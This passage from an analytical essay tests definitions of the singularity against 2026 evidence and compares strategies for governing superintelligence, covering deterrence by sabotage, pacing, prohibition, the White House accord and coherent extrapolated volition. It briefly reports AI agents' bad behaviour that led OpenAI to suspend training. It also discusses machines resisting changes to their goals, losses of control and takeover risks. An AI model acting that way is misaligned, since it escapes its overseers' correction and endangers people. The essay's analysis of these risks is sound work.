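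In politics, the appeals by Amodei and by Chan and colleagues are clear responses to an expected threshold, as a social singularity requires, but most of the interruptions to AI development were not. InfoCom reports that OpenAI suspended some training in August while it added safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, and suspended training of its most advanced models again after finding more bad behaviour by agents. Both times, OpenAI was reacting to things its agents had already done. President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI.

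### The verdicts

The table applies each definition to the evidence available by the end of November 2026.

| Definition | Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology improves exponentially or faster | The length of task that AI can complete doubles every few months | Met, but also met years ago |
| Recursive self-improvement, broad sense | AI contributes to research that improves the next AI | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Met |
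| Recursive self-improvement, strict sense | An AI system develops its successor with full autonomy | Anthropic reports no fully autonomous area of research | Not met |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Better AI is enough to keep speeding up progress, without more staff or computers | Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 9% gain in research effort per point of capability, against the 15% needed | Not met, but the margin is uncertain |
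| Intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it | AI makes years of progress in months | Progress has been largely steady | Not met |
| Finite-time singularity | Growth follows a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date | Different growth curves look alike in early data | Cannot be tested |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | A machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | GPT-6 fails at some tasks that experienced researchers complete | Not met |
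| Vinge's strong claim | Nobody can know anything about what follows | People make forecasts, but nobody can check them yet | Cannot be tested |
| Vinge's mild claim | Progress becomes less knowable than before | Nobody has a measure of how knowable progress is | Cannot be tested |
| Kurzweil's merger | Human brains connect to artificial neurons in the cloud | No one has such a connection | Not met |
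| Ulam's sentence | Human affairs as we know them cannot continue | Employers are hiring, and governments still argue over what to regulate | Not met |
| Transformative AI | AI causes a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution | Any such change would be in its first years | Cannot be tested yet |
| Gradual disempowerment | People irreversibly lose influence over their society | Some supervision of AI has passed to AI, but people could take it back | Cannot be tested yet |
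| Social singularity | Expecting the technology causes a lasting break in society | Scientists and executives call for limits, but institutions work much as before | Not met |
| Altman's gentle singularity | Wonders become routine, bit by bit | Almost any successful new product fits | Cannot be tested |

Much of the dispute about whether the singularity has begun arises because some people mean a process and others mean a finished state. A process begins with its first small instance. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions "minor examples" of AI already helping to improve AI, including work from 2022 that used it to find better algorithms for training neural networks. By Amodei's broad definition, then, recursive self-improvement has started, but it had started by 2022, which makes 2026 an odd year to announce it. Marcus was looking for a finished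 state. He had made a bet about ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should be able to do, and he counted at most two that AI had managed. He has a stake in that count, and it may be out of date because he made it before OpenAI released GPT-6, but one failed task is enough to support his claim that AI has not reached that state.

Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. He asked for a machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities, but the explosion requires only one that is better at designing machines. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have autonomously found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and that in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will succeed. A system might become excellent at AI research while remaining a poor novelist. The explosion could then be well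 under way without any machine meeting Good's definition, and someone waiting for one that did would notice too late.

The verdicts on self-sustaining acceleration and the intelligence explosion are the most likely to change soon. Chan and colleagues point out that an explosion driven by software alone would require self-sustaining acceleration. If the July estimate by Cunningham and colleagues still holds, such an explosion hasn't begun. But their data came from before most of the speed-up that Amodei describes, and if he is right, the estimate may be too low. Settling this would require figures on how much each new model adds to research, and the laboratories hold most of those.

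Claims about transformative AI and gradual disempowerment will become easier to test, since historians will eventually have data on wages and output and records of who made decisions. More time won't make Altman's version of the singularity easier to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation Altman describes has arrived. If AI progress stalled for ten years, Altman could say, without contradicting his essay, that the singularity was happening slowly.

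### How wording changes what experts appear to believe

Surveys of experts have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, reports that in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The institute calls it the largest survey of machine-learning researchers up to that time. A hurried reader might conclude that experts thought an explosion slightly more likely than not.

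The figure doesn't support that, because it gives the share of people whose estimates reached a threshold rather than a probability. Groups with different average estimates could produce the same 53%. If 53 people out of 100 said 50% and the other 47 said 5%, the average would be about 29%. If the 53 said 90% and the rest said 45%, it would be about 69%.

The question also covered only what could happen once AI had automated most research and development. Respondents considered a feedback loop that, within five years, "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". A researcher who believes that AI won't automate most research for two centuries might still find this quite likely, but she would answer very differently if asked whether an intelligence explosion would begin by 2030.

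The survey also defines an intelligence explosion differently from Chan and colleagues. AI Impacts asked about technological progress, while Chan and colleagues write about progress in AI. Suppose AI companies were making ten years' worth of progress every year by 2030, but new drugs still took a decade to get through trials and new power stations took as long to build as they do now. Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion, but a respondent who took "technological progress" to include medicine and energy would not.

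## Strategies proposed, and the definitions they assume

Anyone who plans for an "intelligence explosion" has to decide what will happen, how fast, and who could influence it, while a survey respondent can leave the term vague. Vinge assumed little about these points when he hesitantly advised amplifying human minds, but later planners assumed much more. None of them accepts that the future is completely unknowable, since a planner needs some expectation of what the plan will do.

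### Building the right machine first

The Singularity Institute wanted to build a "Friendly AI", a machine whose goals are good for people and stay good as it improves itself. Once Yudkowsky had given up the idea that intelligence brings good values with it, his reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The first machine that can improve itself will soon be far more capable than everyone else.
2. It will keep the goals it started with. A man who hates murder would refuse a pill that made him want to commit one, and a machine would resist a change of goals for the same reason.
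3. The first machine's goals will therefore decide what happens afterwards.
4. So a team that knows how to give a machine good goals should finish before anyone else finishes a machine with bad ones.

This strategy assumes a definition by mechanism, in its fastest and most local form, and requires only a small group of researchers to act. In a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, Hanson argued that many firms would improve their machines at about the same pace. If he is right, no single machine would determine what happens, and step 4 would serve no purpose.

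The plan also puts the careful team at a disadvantage. If anyone can build a self-improving machine in 20 years, and giving it reliable goals takes another five, the careful team finishes five years too late unless it starts well ahead or its rivals slow down. If it skips the extra work to catch up, it takes the same risk as the careless teams.

Another worry is that a few programmers would decide everyone's future. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the machine should do what people in general would want if they knew more and thought faster, rather than what its programmers want. This only partly addresses the worry, because the programmers would still choose whose wishes to count and when to switch the machine on.

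Yudkowsky later lost faith in the plan. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that countries should agree to stop trying to build one. He still thinks the outcome depends on the machine's goals, but he no longer expects anyone to get them right in time.

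### Changing the order of inventions

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) proposed that people try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom called this differential technological development. Funders, governments and individual scientists can all do this without having to be the first to develop a technology.

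Bostrom later conjectured in *Superintelligence* that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technically possible. This is a mild form of technological determinism, because it leaves open the order in which those capabilities arrive. The plan works with almost any definition of the singularity, provided people can roughly predict which technologies are coming.

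Differential technological development, the principle of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, doesn't always favour caution about AI. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, it could help with nanotechnology's risks. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the risks of both in turn. Muehlhauser and Salamon applied the principle within AI, and recommended that research on making AI safe should advance faster than research on making it powerful.

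Unfortunately, the same research often speeds up both defences and dangerous capabilities. Researchers who cared about safety helped develop the technique of training language models on human judgments of their answers, which also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in year 10 and the defence against it in year 14, leaving four unprotected years. A research project brings the defence forward to year 11, but companies also use the results to build better models, so the dangerous capability arrives sooner too. If it arrives in year 8, the project has helped, because the gap shrinks to three years, but if it arrives in year 6, the project has done harm, because the gap grows to five.

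A defender of the plan can reply that a funder only needs to know whether the gap will shrink, which is easier to guess than the dates. The answer is fairly obvious for protective masks or better locks on laboratories, but probably not for research on how AI models work inside.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang give states the main role. They expect that if a government saw a rival close to sole control of superintelligence, it would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to seek sole control. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

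The plan assumes that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power and that rivals would see it coming. The second assumption is weaker. Governments can observe missile tests by satellite, but an acceleration in AI research happens inside companies, and current measures might well miss its beginning. A state might therefore strike too late, or strike a laboratory that was only developing a better chatbot.

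*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but lists other difficulties. Threats of sabotage could escalate into war, and they would probably slow AI progress without halting it permanently. If laboratories became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist anyway and suggesting how to keep it stable, not advocating attacks. This defense is reasonable but incomplete. Slowing both sides down is much of what opponents of a race want, but the problem of well-defended laboratories gets worse as companies follow ordinary security advice.

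"Superintelligence Strategy" contrasts MAIM with two more aggressive ideas. One is to use superintelligence to seize a monopoly. The other is a "pivotal act" by a team with a controllable machine. Yudkowsky's illustration was melting the world's advanced AI chips so that nobody else could build a dangerous machine. Under MAIM, other states would have good reason to attack such a team before it finished, even if its intentions were kind.

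### Preparing for many problems at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought focus more on how AI's discoveries would affect society than on who builds the AI. They consider a century of progress compressed into a decade, with explosions in technology and industry following the one in AI. They list ten kinds of "grand challenge", including AI takeover, new weapons, ways of concentrating power or locking in one set of values, the treatment of digital minds, the governance of space, and problems nobody has thought of yet.

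Compressing technological progress into less time matters because institutions don't speed up along with research. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and countries signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. If events had moved ten times as fast, diplomats would have had a little over two years instead of 23 to reach that agreement, while elections and legislatures kept their usual schedules.

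MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that, for some of these challenges, people should make sure that a superintelligence behaves well and leave the rest to it, because it could handle them better than we can. But they point out that some challenges arise before such a machine exists, some opportunities close early, early decisions set precedents, and some measures take a long time whoever designs them. For example, parliaments would still need time to ratify a treaty that a machine drafted in a second.

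This is a good argument for starting early on slow work. It also requires less certainty than Friendly AI does, because laws against seizing power would be useful even if AI progress were slow. It is less helpful to someone who can work on only one of the ten challenges, and it doesn't address whether the explosion should happen at all.

### Prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once most scientists agree that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and once the public strongly supports the project. The AI Safety Newsletter reports over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right. The institute's reasons range from lost jobs and civil liberties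 to human extinction, but it still wants people to have useful AI tools.

The statement doesn't say who should enforce the ban, but presumably only governments could. It defines the ban by a level of ability, which is awkward for a law because a company can't be sure beforehand whether its next model will reach that level. Regulators would need to limit something they can measure in advance, such as the computing power used in training. A limit on computing power would weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a company that stays at the limit would get 27 times as much out of the same computing power after three years.

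Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues in his November essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His point about authoritarian states is a good argument against a ban in America alone, but a much weaker one against a ban that also covers China, though somebody would have to verify that ban. His other two points apply even to a ban that everyone obeys.

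### Deliberate pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI research. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, Clark, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who formerly worked at OpenAI.

The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories were asking for mechanisms that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. A researcher who thinks the present speed is fine can therefore sign the letter.

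Amodei went further in his September essay and wrote that companies must slow down. He had opposed earlier calls for a pause because in 2023 he saw no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Studying the weak models of that year to learn about dangerous ones was, in his view, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which needn't come strictly in order:

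1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

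In November he added an outline for legislation that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits. The plan assumes recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, a gradual process that people can slow while it is under way. If capability jumped from harmless to uncontrollable within days, the evaluators would have nothing to report until it was too late to intervene.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies might not slow down with the standard comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether the companies are in one depends on how dangerous they believe racing is. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both pace themselves, each safely gets 50. If one races alone, it gets the full 100,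 unless its machine escapes control and both get nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the prize, with the same risk that both get nothing.

| What the company does | What its rival does | Average gain if racing has a 20% risk of disaster | Average gain if racing has a 60% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paces itself | Paces itself | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Paces itself | 80 | 40 |
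| Races | Races | 40 | 20 |
| Paces itself | Races | 0 | 0 |

At a 20% risk, a company gains by racing whatever its rival does, so the companies need a law that punishes racing. This stops being true at a risk of 50% in this example. At 60%, a company gains by racing only if it expects its rival to race, so two companies that trusted each other would both slow down. Honest evaluators might create enough trust for this, so they are most useful among companies that already fear the risk. Real companies may also disagree about the risk, in which case the less worried one will race.

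Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the laboratories haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that Amodei would notice in time if safe development turned out to be impossible. Amodei replies that people who distrust companies are right to, and that legislation should make the commitments binding. This answers the first objection better than the second, since a law can require companies to give inspectors access, but nobody has yet agreed on what inspectors would have to find before a company must stop.

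### Where the plans conflict

Someone could support several of these plans at once. Preparing for new weapons is compatible with pacing AI research, and both fit well with differential development. But the plans differ sharply on how to judge a careful developer who gets far ahead.

| Plan | Who acts | What it assumes about the singularity | How it treats a careful developer who gets far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
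| Friendly AI | A small research team | One machine improves itself quickly and decides the outcome | As the remedy |
| Differential development | Funders, governments, scientists | Technologies arrive in an order that people can change | As helpful only if protection advances faster than danger |
| Deterrence | Rival states | Superintelligence gives its owner decisive power, and rivals can see it coming | As a target for sabotage |
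| Broad preparation | Governments and other institutions | AI compresses decades of change into years | As no substitute for early work on slow problems |
| Prohibition | Governments | Superintelligence is a level of ability that nobody should reach yet | As a lawbreaker, if it tries to build superintelligence |
| Pacing | Companies, then governments | AI improves AI in a gradual process that people can slow | As an example to rivals, but also a reason for them to hurry |

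Amodei acknowledges the tension in the last row. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company with good safety practices attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy the practices to keep up. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi considers this a bad trade-off. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate, so its competitors are hurrying towards superintelligence to catch up with a company that sets a poor example. The disagreement depends partly on how much Anthropic's lead speeds up superintelligence and how much it advances safety work, and neither man gives figures for these. The trade-off would be good if the lead brought superintelligence forward by a year but gave every company's safety work the equivalent of two extra years, and bad if those figures were reversed.

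Security is another source of conflict. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants stronger protection against the theft of AI models and restrictions on sending advanced chips to China. Protection against theft is likely to make sabotage harder, but deterrence depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Amodei's advice would therefore tend to produce the unstable situation that *Against racing to AGI* warns about if every laboratory followed it.

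Amodei sees the chip restrictions as giving democratic countries a large enough lead to slow down safely. The essayist Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the Chinese side dismissed the call for pacing as a "Cold War playbook", and that a state newspaper called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. So although the restrictions make Amodei's second step feasible, they may make the third harder.

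### Facts and ends

One way to separate disputes about facts from disputes about ends is to ask who would still disagree if the facts were settled. When he was younger, Yudkowsky wanted to build a Friendly AI. He has since changed his estimate of the odds of success, but both then and now he would choose a good machine over no machine if he were sure of getting one. Much of the dispute between advocates of Friendly AI and advocates of deterrence is also factual, because it depends on whether one project could pull far ahead and whether outsiders would notice.

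The 2025 statement requires both that superintelligence be safe and that the public accept it, and its signatories would not all be satisfied by the same discovery. Proof that a certain design was safe would meet the first condition, but the public could still refuse, perhaps because people didn't want to live alongside superior minds. Someone who wants superintelligence as soon as it is safe would not require public acceptance. They disagree with people who would require it about who is entitled to decide, and experiments can't resolve that disagreement.

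As a similar test of Amodei's view, Zvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. If Amodei says yes, he objects to a pause only because he doubts that China would take part, and inspectors or treaties might change his mind. If he says no, as Zvi suspects he would, he objects to the pause itself.

Recommendations about how fast to develop AI often depend on both factual estimates and values. Suppose faster medical progress through AI would save 20 million lives a year, so that a two-year delay would lose 40 million lives. If the delay lowered the risk of human extinction by 2 percentage points, it would save an expected 160 million of the 8 billion people alive today, and someone who counts only those people would favour it. If it lowered the risk by only 0.4 points, it would save an expected 32 million, and the same person would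 oppose it. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent would favour the delay in both cases. These two people could therefore accept the same figures and disagree about the delay, or both support it despite their different values. A list of signatories to a proposal doesn't show whether they share the same values or only support the same policy.

### What experts agree on

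*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, with 50 statements about what leading laboratories should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% at least somewhat agreed that laboratories should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities, allow outside audits, restrict unsafe uses, and have people try to make the model misbehave. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements.

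That result is impressive even if all 41 experts who didn't answer would have disagreed, because the five practices would still have had the support of about 50 people out of 92. But the practices are compatible with nearly every plan. A supporter of prohibition wants dangerous-capability tests to know what to ban, and a company in a hurry wants them to feel justified in selling its product. They could run the same test, get the same result and disagree about whether to release the model.

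The much larger AI Impacts survey of the same year had questions closer to strategy. Respondents broadly agreed that safety research should get more priority than it did, but disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. Both surveys predate the agents and incidents of 2026, so opinions on speed may have changed since.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding",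 but it isn't legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing.

According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, so an auditor could certify that a laboratory's monitoring works perfectly while the laboratory builds something most people would want to forbid.

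The accord's signatories agree on procedure but disagree about where it should lead. Amodei regards the accord as a step towards pacing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord might still matter later, because its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the measures into law. The law firm Arnold & Porter also notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. On 4 October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its conclusions aren't due until about February 2027.

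### A dialogue with two names

In late September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. It was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

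In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They would also set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi also called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) from the Chinese state outlet Global Times.

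Both governments therefore say that humans should stay in control, but neither specifies which humans. Control by a company's owners, a general or a party committee would satisfy either statement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, at the same summit, opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Three days earlier, his government had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China opposed those rules. Bessent said that the countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

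A warning channel can be useful to governments that don't share a strategy. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. The new channel could support deterrence by letting a government explain that an accident wasn't an attack, or it could become the first part of Amodei's third step, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

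The American name also makes it harder to tell what the dialogue is about. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter explain that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, which covers machine systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. An ordinary spam filter would qualify. Under this definition, superintelligence has existed for decades, and the ban proposed in the 2025 statement would apply to spam filters as well as the future systems its signatories had in mind.

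The order gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt. It did not say whether the proposal would be public. Trump has since said that the US stock market regulator will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and might face a free-speech challenge. Under such a rule, an investor who read that a company was "developing super intelligence" could not tell from the phrase whether it was trying to build the ultraintelligent machine Good described or better software for sorting invoices.

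## Whether there is an agreed idea of wisdom

Several of these plans buy time, but extra time is only useful to people who use it well. Many writers say this requires wisdom. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's concept, the novelist David Brin warned that the means of mass destruction were spreading so fast that everyone was doomed without "a rapid expansion in sanity and wisdom". Anyone who wants to plan for this expansion has to know what wisdom is, how to recognise it, and which of two plans is wiser.

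Brin didn't define wisdom. He thought that the education and sagacity of Western citizens had never been higher, but he gave no measure of sagacity comparable to years of schooling. He was more specific about institutions. In his view, science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people holding one another to account, which requires open information. Open information is a sensible thing to want, but voters who can see everything their government does may still make foolish choices.

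### The wisdom race

In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016), the cosmologist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. He argues that wisdom could once lag behind because people learned from their mistakes. They invented fire and later fire extinguishers, then cars and later seat belts. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, one mistake might leave no chance to learn from it, so he thinks wisdom now has to come first.

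This is a good argument for foresight, but it's hard to tell what else counts as wisdom. Tegmark's examples include airbags, driving schools, compassion, laws and research on keeping AI beneficial. Airbags are also technology, so they count on both sides of the race. He also reports that wisdom "gained significant momentum" in 2015, when donors gave millions of dollars to AI safety research. If a government doubled its spending on such research in the same year its courts lost the power to enforce safety rules, nobody could say whether its wisdom had grown or shrunk.

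Tegmark blames humanity's poor record on bad Nash equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing course alone although everyone would gain if all changed together. Suppose ten boats are fishing a bay so heavily that the stock will collapse. Each captain may understand this and still keep fishing, because one boat's restraint wouldn't save the fish. The captains need an enforceable agreement rather than more understanding. If such an agreement counts as wisdom, then wisdom is partly a property of institutions, and teaching the captains to be wiser may not help much.

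The example also weakens the usual evidence that wisdom has fallen behind. Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap* cites growing climate and mental health crises, but a crisis can arise among people who each judge their own situation well. The same page quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson as writing that humanity has "Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology". His line at least separates emotions from institutions, and the two would need different remedies.

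The race also doesn't clearly favour one plan over another. In an interview with The World (2017), Tegmark said that stopping technology was impossible and that people should try to win the race instead. Eight years later his institute published the call for a ban on superintelligence. He may have been consistent, since a ban on one technology leaves the others alone. But someone who accepted everything he wrote about the race in 2016 could have either supported or opposed the ban.

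### Leaving the question to better judges

Some writers would leave it to a machine, or to later generations, to work out what is wise. The most detailed version is Yudkowsky's proposal, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

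The full proposal applies this to everyone alive. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The third condition is for people who reject some of their own desires. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but wishes he were free of hatred. If he would be horrified by the murder once the hatred was gone, his volition doesn't include killing Steve.

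The machine would then have to judge how much to trust its predictions. Yudkowsky has it estimate how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are (spread), how far they contradict each other (muddle), and how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now (distance). It acts where many people's wishes agree strongly and clearly. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing something about. If the predictions become too chaotic, the machine calls a programmer or shuts itself down.

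He intended this only as a starting point. The machine would determine what people wanted to replace it, which might be a constitution, a different machine or no machine at all. Within two days of drafting the essay, he had begun to doubt that his rules about agreement belonged in the first version, because they might make its mistakes too hard to correct. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends the proposal only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give a very advanced machine a complicated goal.

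One objection is that the programmers would still choose whose wishes count. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He replies with a thought experiment in which religious extremists are building the machine. They ask what advice they would give an enemy who was building one and honestly feared making a mistake. Telling him to obey their scripture would be useless, because he wouldn't. They could more usefully tell him to distrust his present opinions and include everyone in the extrapolation, and they should then take the same advice. This is quite persuasive for people who think they might be wrong. Someone certain of their scripture has no reason to accept a procedure that might overrule it, and Yudkowsky sets such people aside from the start.

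Another objection is that people may want different things however much they learn. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. Education changes what people want as well as how they pursue it, so the hunter-gatherer might not recognize his educated self's wants as his own. The order of learning could matter too. A woman who studied evolutionary biology and then theology might reach different convictions than if she had studied theology first.

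Yudkowsky's machine would treat such cases as spread and leave them open. That protects pluralism, but if most serious moral disagreements turned out this way, the machine would do very little and people would have to settle them by the usual means. He also considered letting each person's volition govern their own life. He rejected this as a first step because a collective procedure could later choose an individual one, but separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules between them. He worried too that infants' own wishes might not include growing up.

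It would also be hard to tell whether the machine had succeeded. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including its interracial marriages. He expects that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people today. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But if good outcomes can horrify people, the judge's horror would be poor evidence that an outcome is bad.

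Ord and MacAskill would leave it to people to decide what future humanity wants. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then take as long as it needs to decide, possibly centuries, before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the Long Reflection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill doubts that anything quite like it will happen but considers it an ideal worth approximating.

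The Long Reflection leaves more room for disagreement than a machine's predictions do, because people with different values would keep arguing. But somebody would have to decide which actions were irreversible, stop everyone from taking them, and announce when the reflection was over. Hanson objected in 2021 that only a very strong world government could do this, and that it might never give up its power. A supporter could answer that the restrictions might be narrow. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, states put their territorial claims on hold without a world government. But those states had little to gain by breaking the treaty, while a state that could settle other star systems or build its own values permanently into powerful machines might gain a great deal.

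The other worry is delay. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies beyond reach each year, so a century's delay hardly matters for the distant future. It matters much more to people alive now. About 60 million people die every year, and if advanced machines could prevent half of those deaths, a century without them would lose three billion lives. But the reflection needn't delay medicine, so this objection holds only if people can't get the medicine without also building the machines that make irreversible choices possible.

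In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that if superintelligent successors could solve the eternal questions quickly, philosophers today would do better to postpone some of those questions and work on making sure that there will be competent successors. He reasons that when someone solves a problem that others would have solved ten years later, their contribution is that the world has the solution ten years sooner.

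Leaving philosophical questions to a competent successor works only if the builders don't need the answers themselves. They can put off deciding whether numbers exist, but not whose wishes a machine should serve or whether it can suffer, if the answers affect how they should build it. The word "competent" is also ambiguous, because a successor could reason brilliantly about the wrong ends, with disastrous results.

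### What wisdom researchers agree on

Psychologists have studied wisdom for decades and tried to agree on a definition. Igor Grossmann and other researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to debate their differences, guided by a survey of scientists who study wisdom and related subjects. In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), they report that empirical approaches converge on "the morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Sternberg's commentary, *The Missing Links* (2020), lists its four parts in this common model: balancing viewpoints, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, adapting to the context and considering several perspectives. The moral part consists of aspirations to balance one's own interests against other people's and to care about a shared humanity.

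The journal printed nine critical commentaries alongside the article. Sternberg found the model useful and largely consistent with his own theory, but thought it lacked four crucial elements. Lees and Young (2020) argued in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* that a wise person must also be able to work out what other people think and feel.

Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life*, accepts the model as an account of wise reasoning but doubts that it covers wise behaviour. She writes that after twenty years of research she could probably give a high-scoring answer to an imaginary person's problem, but she still sometimes yells and slams doors. People reason less wisely when they imagine their own partner has been unfaithful than when they imagine it happening to somebody else, and she attributes much of the difference to emotion and to having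 a personal stake.

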